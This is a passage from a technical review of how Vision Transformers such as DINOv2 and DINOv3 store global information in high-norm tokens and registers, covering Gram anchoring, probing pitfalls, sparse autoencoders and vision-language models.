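They chose registers because these performed best of the three remedies, although the scores hardly differ. Some high-norm patches remained with the attention bias, which is a problem for the view that high-norm tokens exist only to supply a constant, because the bias already supplies one. The attention bias did prevent high norms in Marouani and colleagues' smaller models, so the result may depend on model size or training details.

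#### Better classification, worse segmentation

Siméoni and colleagues trained this model for a million steps. ImageNet accuracy improved throughout, but segmentation performance on VOC began to decline after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. A ViT-g declined less.

The researchers chose one patch in an image and mapped its similarity to all the others. At 200,000 training steps, the map was smooth, and the similar patches were where one would expect them. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches had also become similar to the chosen patch.

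The researchers distinguish this from the problem Darcet and colleagues described, because patch norms stayed stable while the patches grew more similar to [CLS]. Segmentation was best when that similarity was low. They attribute the decline to an unstable balance between the two training losses, with the whole-image loss gradually dominating the patch loss.

This is the clearest sign that global information can spread through ordinary patches even when the high norms move to the registers. Registers don't stop patches from attending to [CLS], and Ma and colleagues cite DINOv3 as a hint that registers may not be enough at larger scales. But Siméoni and colleagues didn't probe the patches for global information at different stages of training, so the evidence rests on similarity.

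Higher similarity between [CLS] and the patches may not mean that information has moved between them. In the same model, a few coordinates become extremely large in every patch and keep growing during training. Their values are similar across patches and images, and removing them after training makes little difference. If [CLS] has the same large coordinates, they could raise its similarity to the patches, unless the researchers measured similarity after the final layer normalization, which shrinks these coordinates. The large coordinates wouldn't explain the decline in segmentation performance, though, because the segmentation probe uses normalized features.

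#### Gram anchoring

Siméoni and colleagues repaired the patches with an additional loss. They kept an early version of the network, from before the decline, and called it the Gram teacher. Let each row of X_S be a patch output of the current network, scaled to length 1, and each row of X_G the corresponding output of the Gram teacher. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \right\rVert_F^2$$

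Each matrix product contains the cosine similarities between all pairs of patches in the image, and the loss adds up the squared differences between the two matrices. The patch vectors can change as long as their similarities stay the same.

This loss penalizes a global component that all patches share. For example, two patches whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1 have a similarity of 0. Adding the same vector to both, also of length 1 and perpendicular to each, raises their similarity to 0.5 and increases the loss. But the loss doesn't exclude all global information, because a patch can still encode the image's class in a weak component that barely affects its similarity to other patches.

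The researchers added the loss only after a million steps, when the patches had already deteriorated. Performance on segmentation and other tasks that need local detail then improved markedly within 10,000 steps. The quick recovery suggests that the network could still compute good local features, but that they were no longer clear in its output.

The next table shows the effect of different Gram teachers. In the last two rows, the teacher processed images at twice the normal resolution, and the researchers then shrank its feature maps to the usual size, which made them smoother.

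| Gram teacher | ImageNet (%) | ADE20K segmentation (%) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| from step 200,000 | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| from step 200,000, double resolution | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| from step 100,000, double resolution | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

Segmentation improves by up to 5.4 points, while ImageNet accuracy falls by at most 0.3. The model can evidently classify images well without the deteriorated patches. A teacher from the end of the million steps gave worse results, as expected, because its patches had already deteriorated.

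The smaller DINOv3 models didn't need the Gram anchoring loss while learning to imitate the large one, because their patches stayed consistent without it. Parodi and colleagues found that DINOv3 scored best on segmentation, but they caution that it also differs from DINOv2 in patch size, position encoding and the way the small models learn from the large one. So their comparison can't isolate the effect of Gram anchoring.

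Better segmentation also doesn't guarantee that a patch token has kept all its local information. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) compares standard Gram anchoring with a version that uses a DINO model as the reference. It separately measures how well patches showing the same place match across two views of a scene and how well a probe can recover a patch's visual appearance. At size B, the DINO reference greatly improved matching but had small, mixed effects on appearance recovery. At size L, it made appearance easier to recover from the deep layers but didn't consistently improve matching. Gram anchoring compares patches only within a single view, so it doesn't directly require either property.

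## Consequences for probing and interpretation

Most people who study a Vision Transformer didn't train it, so they can't control where it stores global information. Several common choices about which tokens to read, how to compare them and what to count as evidence can lead to wrong conclusions.

### Choosing what a probe reads

A probe's score depends on which hidden states it receives.

| Input to the probe | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
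|---|---|---|
| one random patch token | single tokens hold the property | whether it came from the patch, its neighbors or the whole image |
| [CLS] | the model has gathered the property into its summary | which patches supplied it |
| average of the patch tokens | the patches hold it jointly | whether many tokens supply it or a few |
| attentive pooling | at least some tokens hold it | which ones, unless the weights are published |
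| registers | the extra tokens hold it | whether the rest of the model uses it |

A low probe score on single tokens doesn't show that the information is missing, because weak evidence can add up over many tokens. Researchers should also record whether each token lies on the object, because otherwise they may mistake local evidence of the class, such as a dog's ear, for global information.

A few high-norm tokens can contribute disproportionately to the patch average. In DINOv2 ViT-g, these tokens nearly all point the same way, so six of them, with an average norm of 434, add up to a vector of length 2,600. The other 250 tokens have an average norm of 57.6 and point in many directions. If each pair is 73 degrees apart, they add up to a length of about 7,900. In that case, about 2% of the tokens supply a quarter of the total. Averaging after the final layer normalization avoids most of this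 imbalance.

Attentive pooling trains a vector w together with the classifier, which receives a weighted sum of the tokens:

$$p = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i(w\cdot h_i)$$

A probe with learned attention pooling can put nearly all its weight on one high-norm token if that token holds the class information. If the evidence is in the patches that show the object, as it probably is in masked autoencoders, the probe can put its weight on those patches instead. Both cases can produce the same probe score, so researchers should report the pooling weights and then retrain the pooling without the high-norm tokens. They should also normalize the tokens before pooling, because the dot product w·h between the learned query w and a token h scales with the length of h.

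#### Do registers add anything to [CLS]?

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* compares linear classifiers on joined vectors from DINOv2 models with four registers. The table gives their ImageNet accuracy in percent.

| Input to the classifier | S | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] and patch average | 82.28 | 85.07 | 86.62 |
| [CLS], patch average and registers | 82.12 | 84.92 | 86.74 |
| patch average and registers | 81.60 | 83.44 | 86.58 |

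Adding the registers changes accuracy by less than 0.2 points in either direction. Replacing [CLS] with the registers lowers accuracy by 1.6 points at size B but barely changes it at size L. The paper concludes that the registers' global information may overlap with that of [CLS]. This is plausible, but the comparison lacks a classifier on the patch average alone, so we can't tell how much the registers contribute to the last row.

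Registers look more useful when the test images differ from the training images. Yellapragada, Thopalli and colleagues (*Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation*, 2025) trained classifiers on ImageNet and tested them on three harder collections: photographs chosen because they fool classifiers (ImageNet-A), artworks and other renditions (ImageNet-R), and sketches. They joined [CLS] with either the patch average or the register average. All the models below have registers.

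| Model and addition to [CLS] | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Sketches (%) | Anomalies accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, patches | 84.21 | 54.56 | 65.02 | 53.61 | 37.06 |
| B, registers | 83.84 | 57.87 | 68.75 | 55.14 | 33.48 |
| L, patches | 86.70 | 73.65 | 76.31 | 61.86 | 36.82 |
| L, registers | 85.82 | 75.33 | 79.20 | 62.82 | 32.17 |
| g, patches | 87.10 | 75.38 | 79.05 | 62.90 | 37.86 |
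| g, registers | 86.57 | 78.09 | 80.51 | 64.43 | 33.95 |

The last column covers anomaly detection, where the classifier should reject pictures unlike its training data, such as textures or street numbers. It gives the share of these pictures that the classifier wrongly accepts at the confidence threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

Using registers instead of patches lowers ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 to 0.9 points and raises accuracy on the harder collections by 1 to 4 points. Anomaly detection also improves, although this depends on how the classifier measures confidence. With a different measure, the energy score, the giant model's error falls only from 21.25% to 20.86%, and it rises on textures and scenes.

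Yellapragada and colleagues conclude that registers hold information that [CLS] lacks. However, their method also removes the patch average, which may tie the classifier to details typical of ImageNet photographs. A classifier on [CLS] alone would separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one. Anyone who ranks these inputs should therefore test each part alone and use more than one kind of image.

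### Reading attention maps

A map of the attention from [CLS] to the patches leaves out the registers, and plots usually rescale the weights so that the patch with the most attention appears white. If the patches receive 10% of the attention and the registers 90%, the rescaled map looks the same as if the patches received all of it in the same proportions.

Lappe and Giese show what such a map omits. Let X_p and X_r contain the parts of the last layer's attention output that come from patches and registers, with one row per image. The similarities between images are then

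$$XX^\top = X_pX_p^\top + X_rX_r^\top + X_pX_r^\top + X_rX_p^\top$$

The map helps explain only X_p, which fully determines only the first term. At sizes S and B, the patch part arranges images much as the full output does. This is not true of the largest model, so a clean map there is little evidence of what the image representation depends on.

Researchers should therefore report each token group's share of attention and the length of its attention-weighted sum of value vectors, and compare that length with the residual connection's contribution. To claim that the model relies on a bright patch, they need to replace that patch's hidden state and measure the change in the output.

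Cleaner attention maps don't always match objects better, either. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* turns the last layer's maps into outlines and compares them with hand-drawn ones. For DINOv2 ViT-L, the overlap score is 38.3% without registers, 33.9% with trained registers and 38.9% with a test-time register. By pixel accuracy, however, trained registers do best at 91.4%, and the other two both score 87.6%. However well a map matches the objects, it shows only where [CLS] attends.

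Summary statistics of attention can mislead too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OccamToken*, measured how widely [CLS] spreads its attention in an image encoder, using the effective number of attended tokens:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i\Big)$$

The effective number of tokens that [CLS] attends to rose from 42 to 281 with a test-time register. But one attention sink can change this number greatly on its own. If [CLS] attends equally to 576 tokens, the effective number is 576. If one of those tokens instead receives half the attention and the others share the rest equally, it falls to 48. Leaving out the sink and rescaling the remaining weights would show whether attention among the ordinary patches has changed.

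### Measuring similarity

Since a few huge coordinates can push cosine similarity close to 1, a high value is hard to interpret without a baseline.

Li and colleagues hid half of an image's patches and measured the cosine similarity between the test-time register before and after. It was 0.981 when they hid the patches that [CLS] attends to most, and 0.967 when they hid the other half. They conclude that the register contains little local detail. But in DINOv2 ViT-g, register tokens from unrelated images have a similarity of 0.9989. The models differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a similarity of 0.98 may well reflect a substantial change in a register. The similarity between registers of unrelated images in the same model would provide the missing baseline.

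Euclidean distance has the same weakness, because a 5% difference in a coordinate of 500 outweighs a complete change in the rest of the vector if the rest has length 15. Researchers should subtract the average token and report the similarity both with and without the few largest coordinates or directions. To learn what attention can use, they should compare tokens after the layer normalization that precedes it, or compare the keys and values.

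### Training sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by the share of the hidden states' variance it fails to reconstruct, and high-norm tokens can account for nearly all of that variance.

Suppose ordinary tokens have a total variance of 1, and one token in a hundred has an extra component of length 50, always in the same direction. That component has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 50², or about 25. Its direction then accounts for 96% of the total variance, although 99% of the tokens lack the extra component.

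Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found almost exactly this in DINOv2 at size B. After layer 8, one direction holds 96.2% of the variance of the patch tokens. They split the total error E into the error along this direction and the error everywhere else:

$$E_{\text{total}} = w_1 E_1 + (1-w_1)\,E_{\text{rest}}$$

Here w₁ is the dominant direction's share of the variance. The autoencoder reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, so E₁ is close to zero and the total error is only about 4% of the error in the other directions.

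| DINOv2-B | Variance in one direction (%) | Largest norm ÷ median | Total error | Error outside that direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 96.2 | 57.2 | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| activity of 2 neurons moved to a test-time register | 75.7 | 18.6 | 0.085 | 0.349 |
| activity of 50 neurons moved | 4.0 | 2.3 | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| four trained registers | 4.0 | 1.7 | 0.428 | 0.441 |

The autoencoder for the original model looks about 30 times better by total error than the one for the model with trained registers, but the difference is small outside the dominant direction. Researchers should therefore report both the total error and the error outside that direction, especially when comparing models with and without registers.

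Studies of output norms found no high-norm tokens in DINOv2 at size B, but here the largest patch-token norm in the middle of the network is 57 times the median. The test images came from CIFAR-100 and are blurry when enlarged, which may encourage high norms. Still, conclusions about size B that depend on output norms need to be checked at every layer.

#### Features that share one direction

A dominant direction can also produce misleading features. An autoencoder can reconstruct the vector (1, 0) exactly with one feature that points in that direction, or by adding 0.625 × (0.8, 0.6) and 0.625 × (0.8, −0.6), whose second coordinates cancel. A rule that only limits the number of active features allows either.

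If a researcher removes one of the two features in the second version, the remaining vector is (0.5, −0.375). The damage comes partly from an error in the second coordinate that the original vector did not have. Delisle and Tan found that in language models, features of this kind often rank highest by how much damage their removal causes. In five such models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second training run.

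The proposed remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected language models, this raised the share of recurring top-50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

The remedy did less for DINOv2-B. The error outside the dominant direction fell only from 0.343 to 0.333, and the share of all features that recur fell from 28.8% to 16.6%. Some of the original matches may have been superficial, since two features that both point partly along the dominant direction resemble each other even if they otherwise differ. Delisle and Tan don't report results for the vision model's 50 most important features, so it isn't clear whether those became more reliable.

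*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes the simpler precaution of subtracting the average hidden state and scaling every vector to length 1 before training, so a long token can't dominate the loss. Researchers can also leave high-norm tokens out of training, but then they must leave them out of the evaluation too. When Delisle and Tan left them out only during training on the language model GPT-2, the total error rose from 0.004 to 3.5, which is worse than predicting the average every time.

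#### What a background feature describes

Researchers often name a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. This can mislead them when patch tokens hold global information. A feature that is active on grass may be responding to the grass or to a rabbit elsewhere in the image, as some DINOv2 features do.

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), Varma, Rufail and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on register tokens and on the 2.37% of patch tokens with the highest norms, both from layer 8 of DINOv2 size S. A vision-language model then described the nine patches that activated each feature most. It mostly described texture and background for features from the high-norm tokens, and objects and other high-level concepts for features from the registers. The researchers conclude that high-norm tokens mainly carry texture.

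High-norm tokens usually lie on plain background, so a description of the patch will mention texture regardless of what the token encodes. DINOv2 at size S is also a poor choice for this question because it has no separate group of high-norm tokens at its output, so the top 2.37% may just be the ordinary tokens with the largest norms. Varma and colleagues compared the features with CLIP's text concepts and report good agreement, but they give no measure of it.

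Removing the five most active features from each kind of token reduced the similarity of the model's representation to the original by 48.17% for registers and by 0.31% for the long patch tokens. Removing the five least active register features reduced it by almost as much, 47.05%, so the content of the features can't be the main cause. The autoencoder's reconstruction of these tokens has a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the original, and inserting it may cause most of the reduction by itself. Inserting the reconstruction with all its features intact would test this.

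Their results from replacing registers with their averages are harder to explain. Replacing one register had almost no effect, but replacing a second lowered the similarity by about 0.5. Parodi and colleagues replaced all four registers in the same model, and the patch tokens still had a similarity of 0.959 to the originals. The two studies may have computed the averages differently or compared different outputs. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the large drop is weak evidence about what registers store.

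Researchers can avoid the labeling problem by showing the whole image with a map of where the feature is active. Then they can mask the object, as Fel and colleagues did, and check whether the feature disappears from the background.

### High-norm tokens in vision-language models

In a vision-language model such as LLaVA, the language model normally receives any high-norm tokens that the image encoder produces.

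LLaVA-Llama-3-8B doesn't seem to need the outlier tokens in background patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports the same average score of 46.2 with and without them, and scores on the eight benchmarks changed by between −0.5 and +0.8 points. In example pictures, removing the tokens also removed bright spots from the language model's attention to the image.

#### Removing groups of tokens

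In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) removed different groups of tokens just before the language model by replacing each token with the average image token from ImageNet. They then asked the model to list the objects in a photograph or draw a box around one of them. They classed a token as high-norm if its norm was more than two standard deviations above the average.

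| Tokens replaced | LLaVA 7B, naming (%) | LLaVA 7B, locating (%) | LLaVA 13B, naming (%) | LLaVA 13B, locating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58.10 | 35.34 | 65.30 | 46.98 |
| high-norm (1% of tokens) | 59.48 | 35.07 | 64.95 | 46.53 |
| random (1%) | 57.98 | 35.52 | 64.86 | 46.74 |
| object (8%) | 19.44 | 5.92 | 31.41 | 7.37 |
| random (8%) | 56.58 | 35.09 | 63.89 | 45.25 |

High-norm tokens matter no more than the same number of random tokens, while object tokens matter far more. InternVL-3.5, a newer model with a different image encoder, shows the same pattern. Its naming score is 83.30% normally, 83.41% without high-norm tokens and 33.19% without object tokens. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) also found that replacing object tokens does more damage than replacing a similar number of random tokens.

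The models still name the object in 19% to 33% of cases when its tokens are replaced, even though Schaumlöffel and colleagues chose photographs in which the models failed to identify it after image-editing software had painted it out. When the researchers also replaced a border two tokens wide around the object, the figure fell to 11% for LLaVA 7B, 13% for LLaVA 13B and 21% for InternVL.

The encoder may therefore have copied information about the object into other tokens, mostly nearby ones, with some farther away. Some of the models' answers may still be guesses from the scene, and measuring the naming score on the painted-out pictures would show how many. The models don't name every object even with all tokens intact, so the researchers evidently selected the photographs by a somewhat different test.

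These experiments concern objects, which many patch tokens encode directly. Questions about artistic style, lighting or blur would better test whether high-norm tokens help, because DINOv2's registers have features for such properties.

#### Do sinks pass from one model to the other?

Studies disagree about whether the encoder's high-norm tokens become attention sinks in the language model. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) analyzed 300 image-question pairs. Typically, three to five tokens per image had norms above 100 in the encoder, and the language model gave each of them about seven times as much attention as the others.

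*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), by contrast, found that the language model makes little use of these tokens and that its own sinks are different image tokens. *See What You Are Told* (2025) also suggests that the sinks are more likely to come from the language model, because their massive activations occur in the same coordinates as in the base language model.

The findings may be compatible. Four of the 576 image tokens, each receiving seven times the usual attention, together get only about 5% of the attention to the image. They could stand out in an average over many layers without being the strongest sinks in any one layer. Researchers should therefore identify sinks separately in the encoder and in the language model, and check how much the two sets overlap.

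### Registers as summaries for other systems

Some newer systems use the registers that standard models discard. *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from several images and gives each image 16 registers. In a quarter of the layers that normally connect all tokens of all images, only the registers can attend to one another. In later layers, they pass the information they have gathered to the patches of their own image.

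This change reduces the main network's computation during training by about 23%, with no measurable loss in performance. Replacing all the connecting layers in this way lowered performance considerably. A few tokens can therefore carry only part of the exchange between images.

The design of VGGT-Ω also shows how to make registers useful. Some of its layers can pass information between images only through registers, so training can favor registers that carry useful content. DINOv2, by contrast, does not have to use whatever image content its registers hold. Wang and colleagues report that VGGT-Ω's registers improve models that control robots and help connect scenes to language.

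Test-time registers can serve as summaries without any such training. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* builds tokens from the register activity of a frozen encoder and inserts them into a frozen image generator. On ImageNet, this improves quality slightly. The distance between generated and real images (FID, lower is better) falls from 20.5 to 20.1, and a score for agreement with the text rises from 3.6 to 3.9. The gain in speed is larger, with the number of optimization steps needed to reach a target falling from 74 to 52. Inserting registers from unrelated images would show how much of either gain depends on the registers' image content.

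### Locating global information in a new model

The following procedure combines the methods that gave the clearest results and adds the controls that many studies lack.

A plot of the patch token norms after every layer, made from at least a thousand varied images, shows whether a model has high-norm tokens. If it does, they form a second group clearly separate from the rest, and the cutoff should fall between the groups, not at a fixed percentage. If no layer has a second group, the model has no high-norm tokens, but a few patches may still be attention sinks, so the attention that each token receives should be plotted as well.

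A good probing experiment would train a separate probe for each of five token groups: [CLS], registers, high-norm tokens, ordinary tokens on the object and ordinary tokens on the background. It would use the same number of images for each group and train first on single tokens, then on averages of 5, 20 and 100 tokens where the group is large enough. It would include at least one task that requires fine distinctions, such as telling aircraft types apart. Repeating the background probes on images with the object masked would show what the background reveals without it.

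Researchers can test each group of tokens by replacing it with its average, starting at the layer where the group first appears and repeating the replacement after every later layer. High-norm tokens occur at different places in different images, so their average should be taken over the tokens themselves, not over grid positions. Each register should be averaged separately. Researchers can then repeat the test with tokens from one other image, kept consistent across layers, and check whether the output moves toward that image. After each replacement, they should also check for new high-norm tokens.

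**Replace equal numbers of random patches.** If an image has six high-norm tokens, replace six random ordinary background tokens by their average and repeat this with several random draws. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) uses a control of this kind for object tokens in vision-language models. The effect of a group G is the loss of accuracy beyond what random patches cause:

$$\Delta_G = \big(\mathrm{acc} - \mathrm{acc}_G\big) - \big(\mathrm{acc} - \overline{\mathrm{acc}}_{\text{random}}\big) = \overline{\mathrm{acc}}_{\text{random}} - \mathrm{acc}_G$$

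Replacing groups together as well as separately is important. In an invented example, a model with 256 patches and no registers identifies aircraft from [CLS]. The replacement starts before [CLS] contains much information about the image.

| Tokens replaced by averages | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 87 |
| 6 random background tokens | 87 |
| 6 high-norm tokens | 86 |
| 250 ordinary tokens | 84 |
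| all 256 patch tokens | 20 |

Replacing either group alone lowers accuracy by at most 3 points, but replacing both lowers it by 67. Each group must therefore contain enough information for [CLS] to identify most aircraft without the other group. A study that replaced only the high-norm tokens would have found a 1-point drop and might have concluded that their content was useless.

Other results would point to other explanations:

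| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| a probe reads the class from high-norm tokens, but content from another image never affects the output | the information is decodable but the model doesn't use it for this task |
| zeros do damage and averages don't | the model needs a constant from these tokens |
| averages do much more damage than replacing random patches | the model needs image content from these tokens |
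| averages do no damage, but content from another image changes the output | the model uses the content and can manage without it |
| single ordinary tokens score poorly and their average scores well | many tokens hold separate pieces of evidence |
| single background tokens score almost as well as their average, but not with the object masked | many tokens hold copies of similar information about the object |

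If a replacement does damage, researchers can repeat it from progressively later layers. The layer at which the damage disappears shows roughly when the rest of the model has finished using information from that group.
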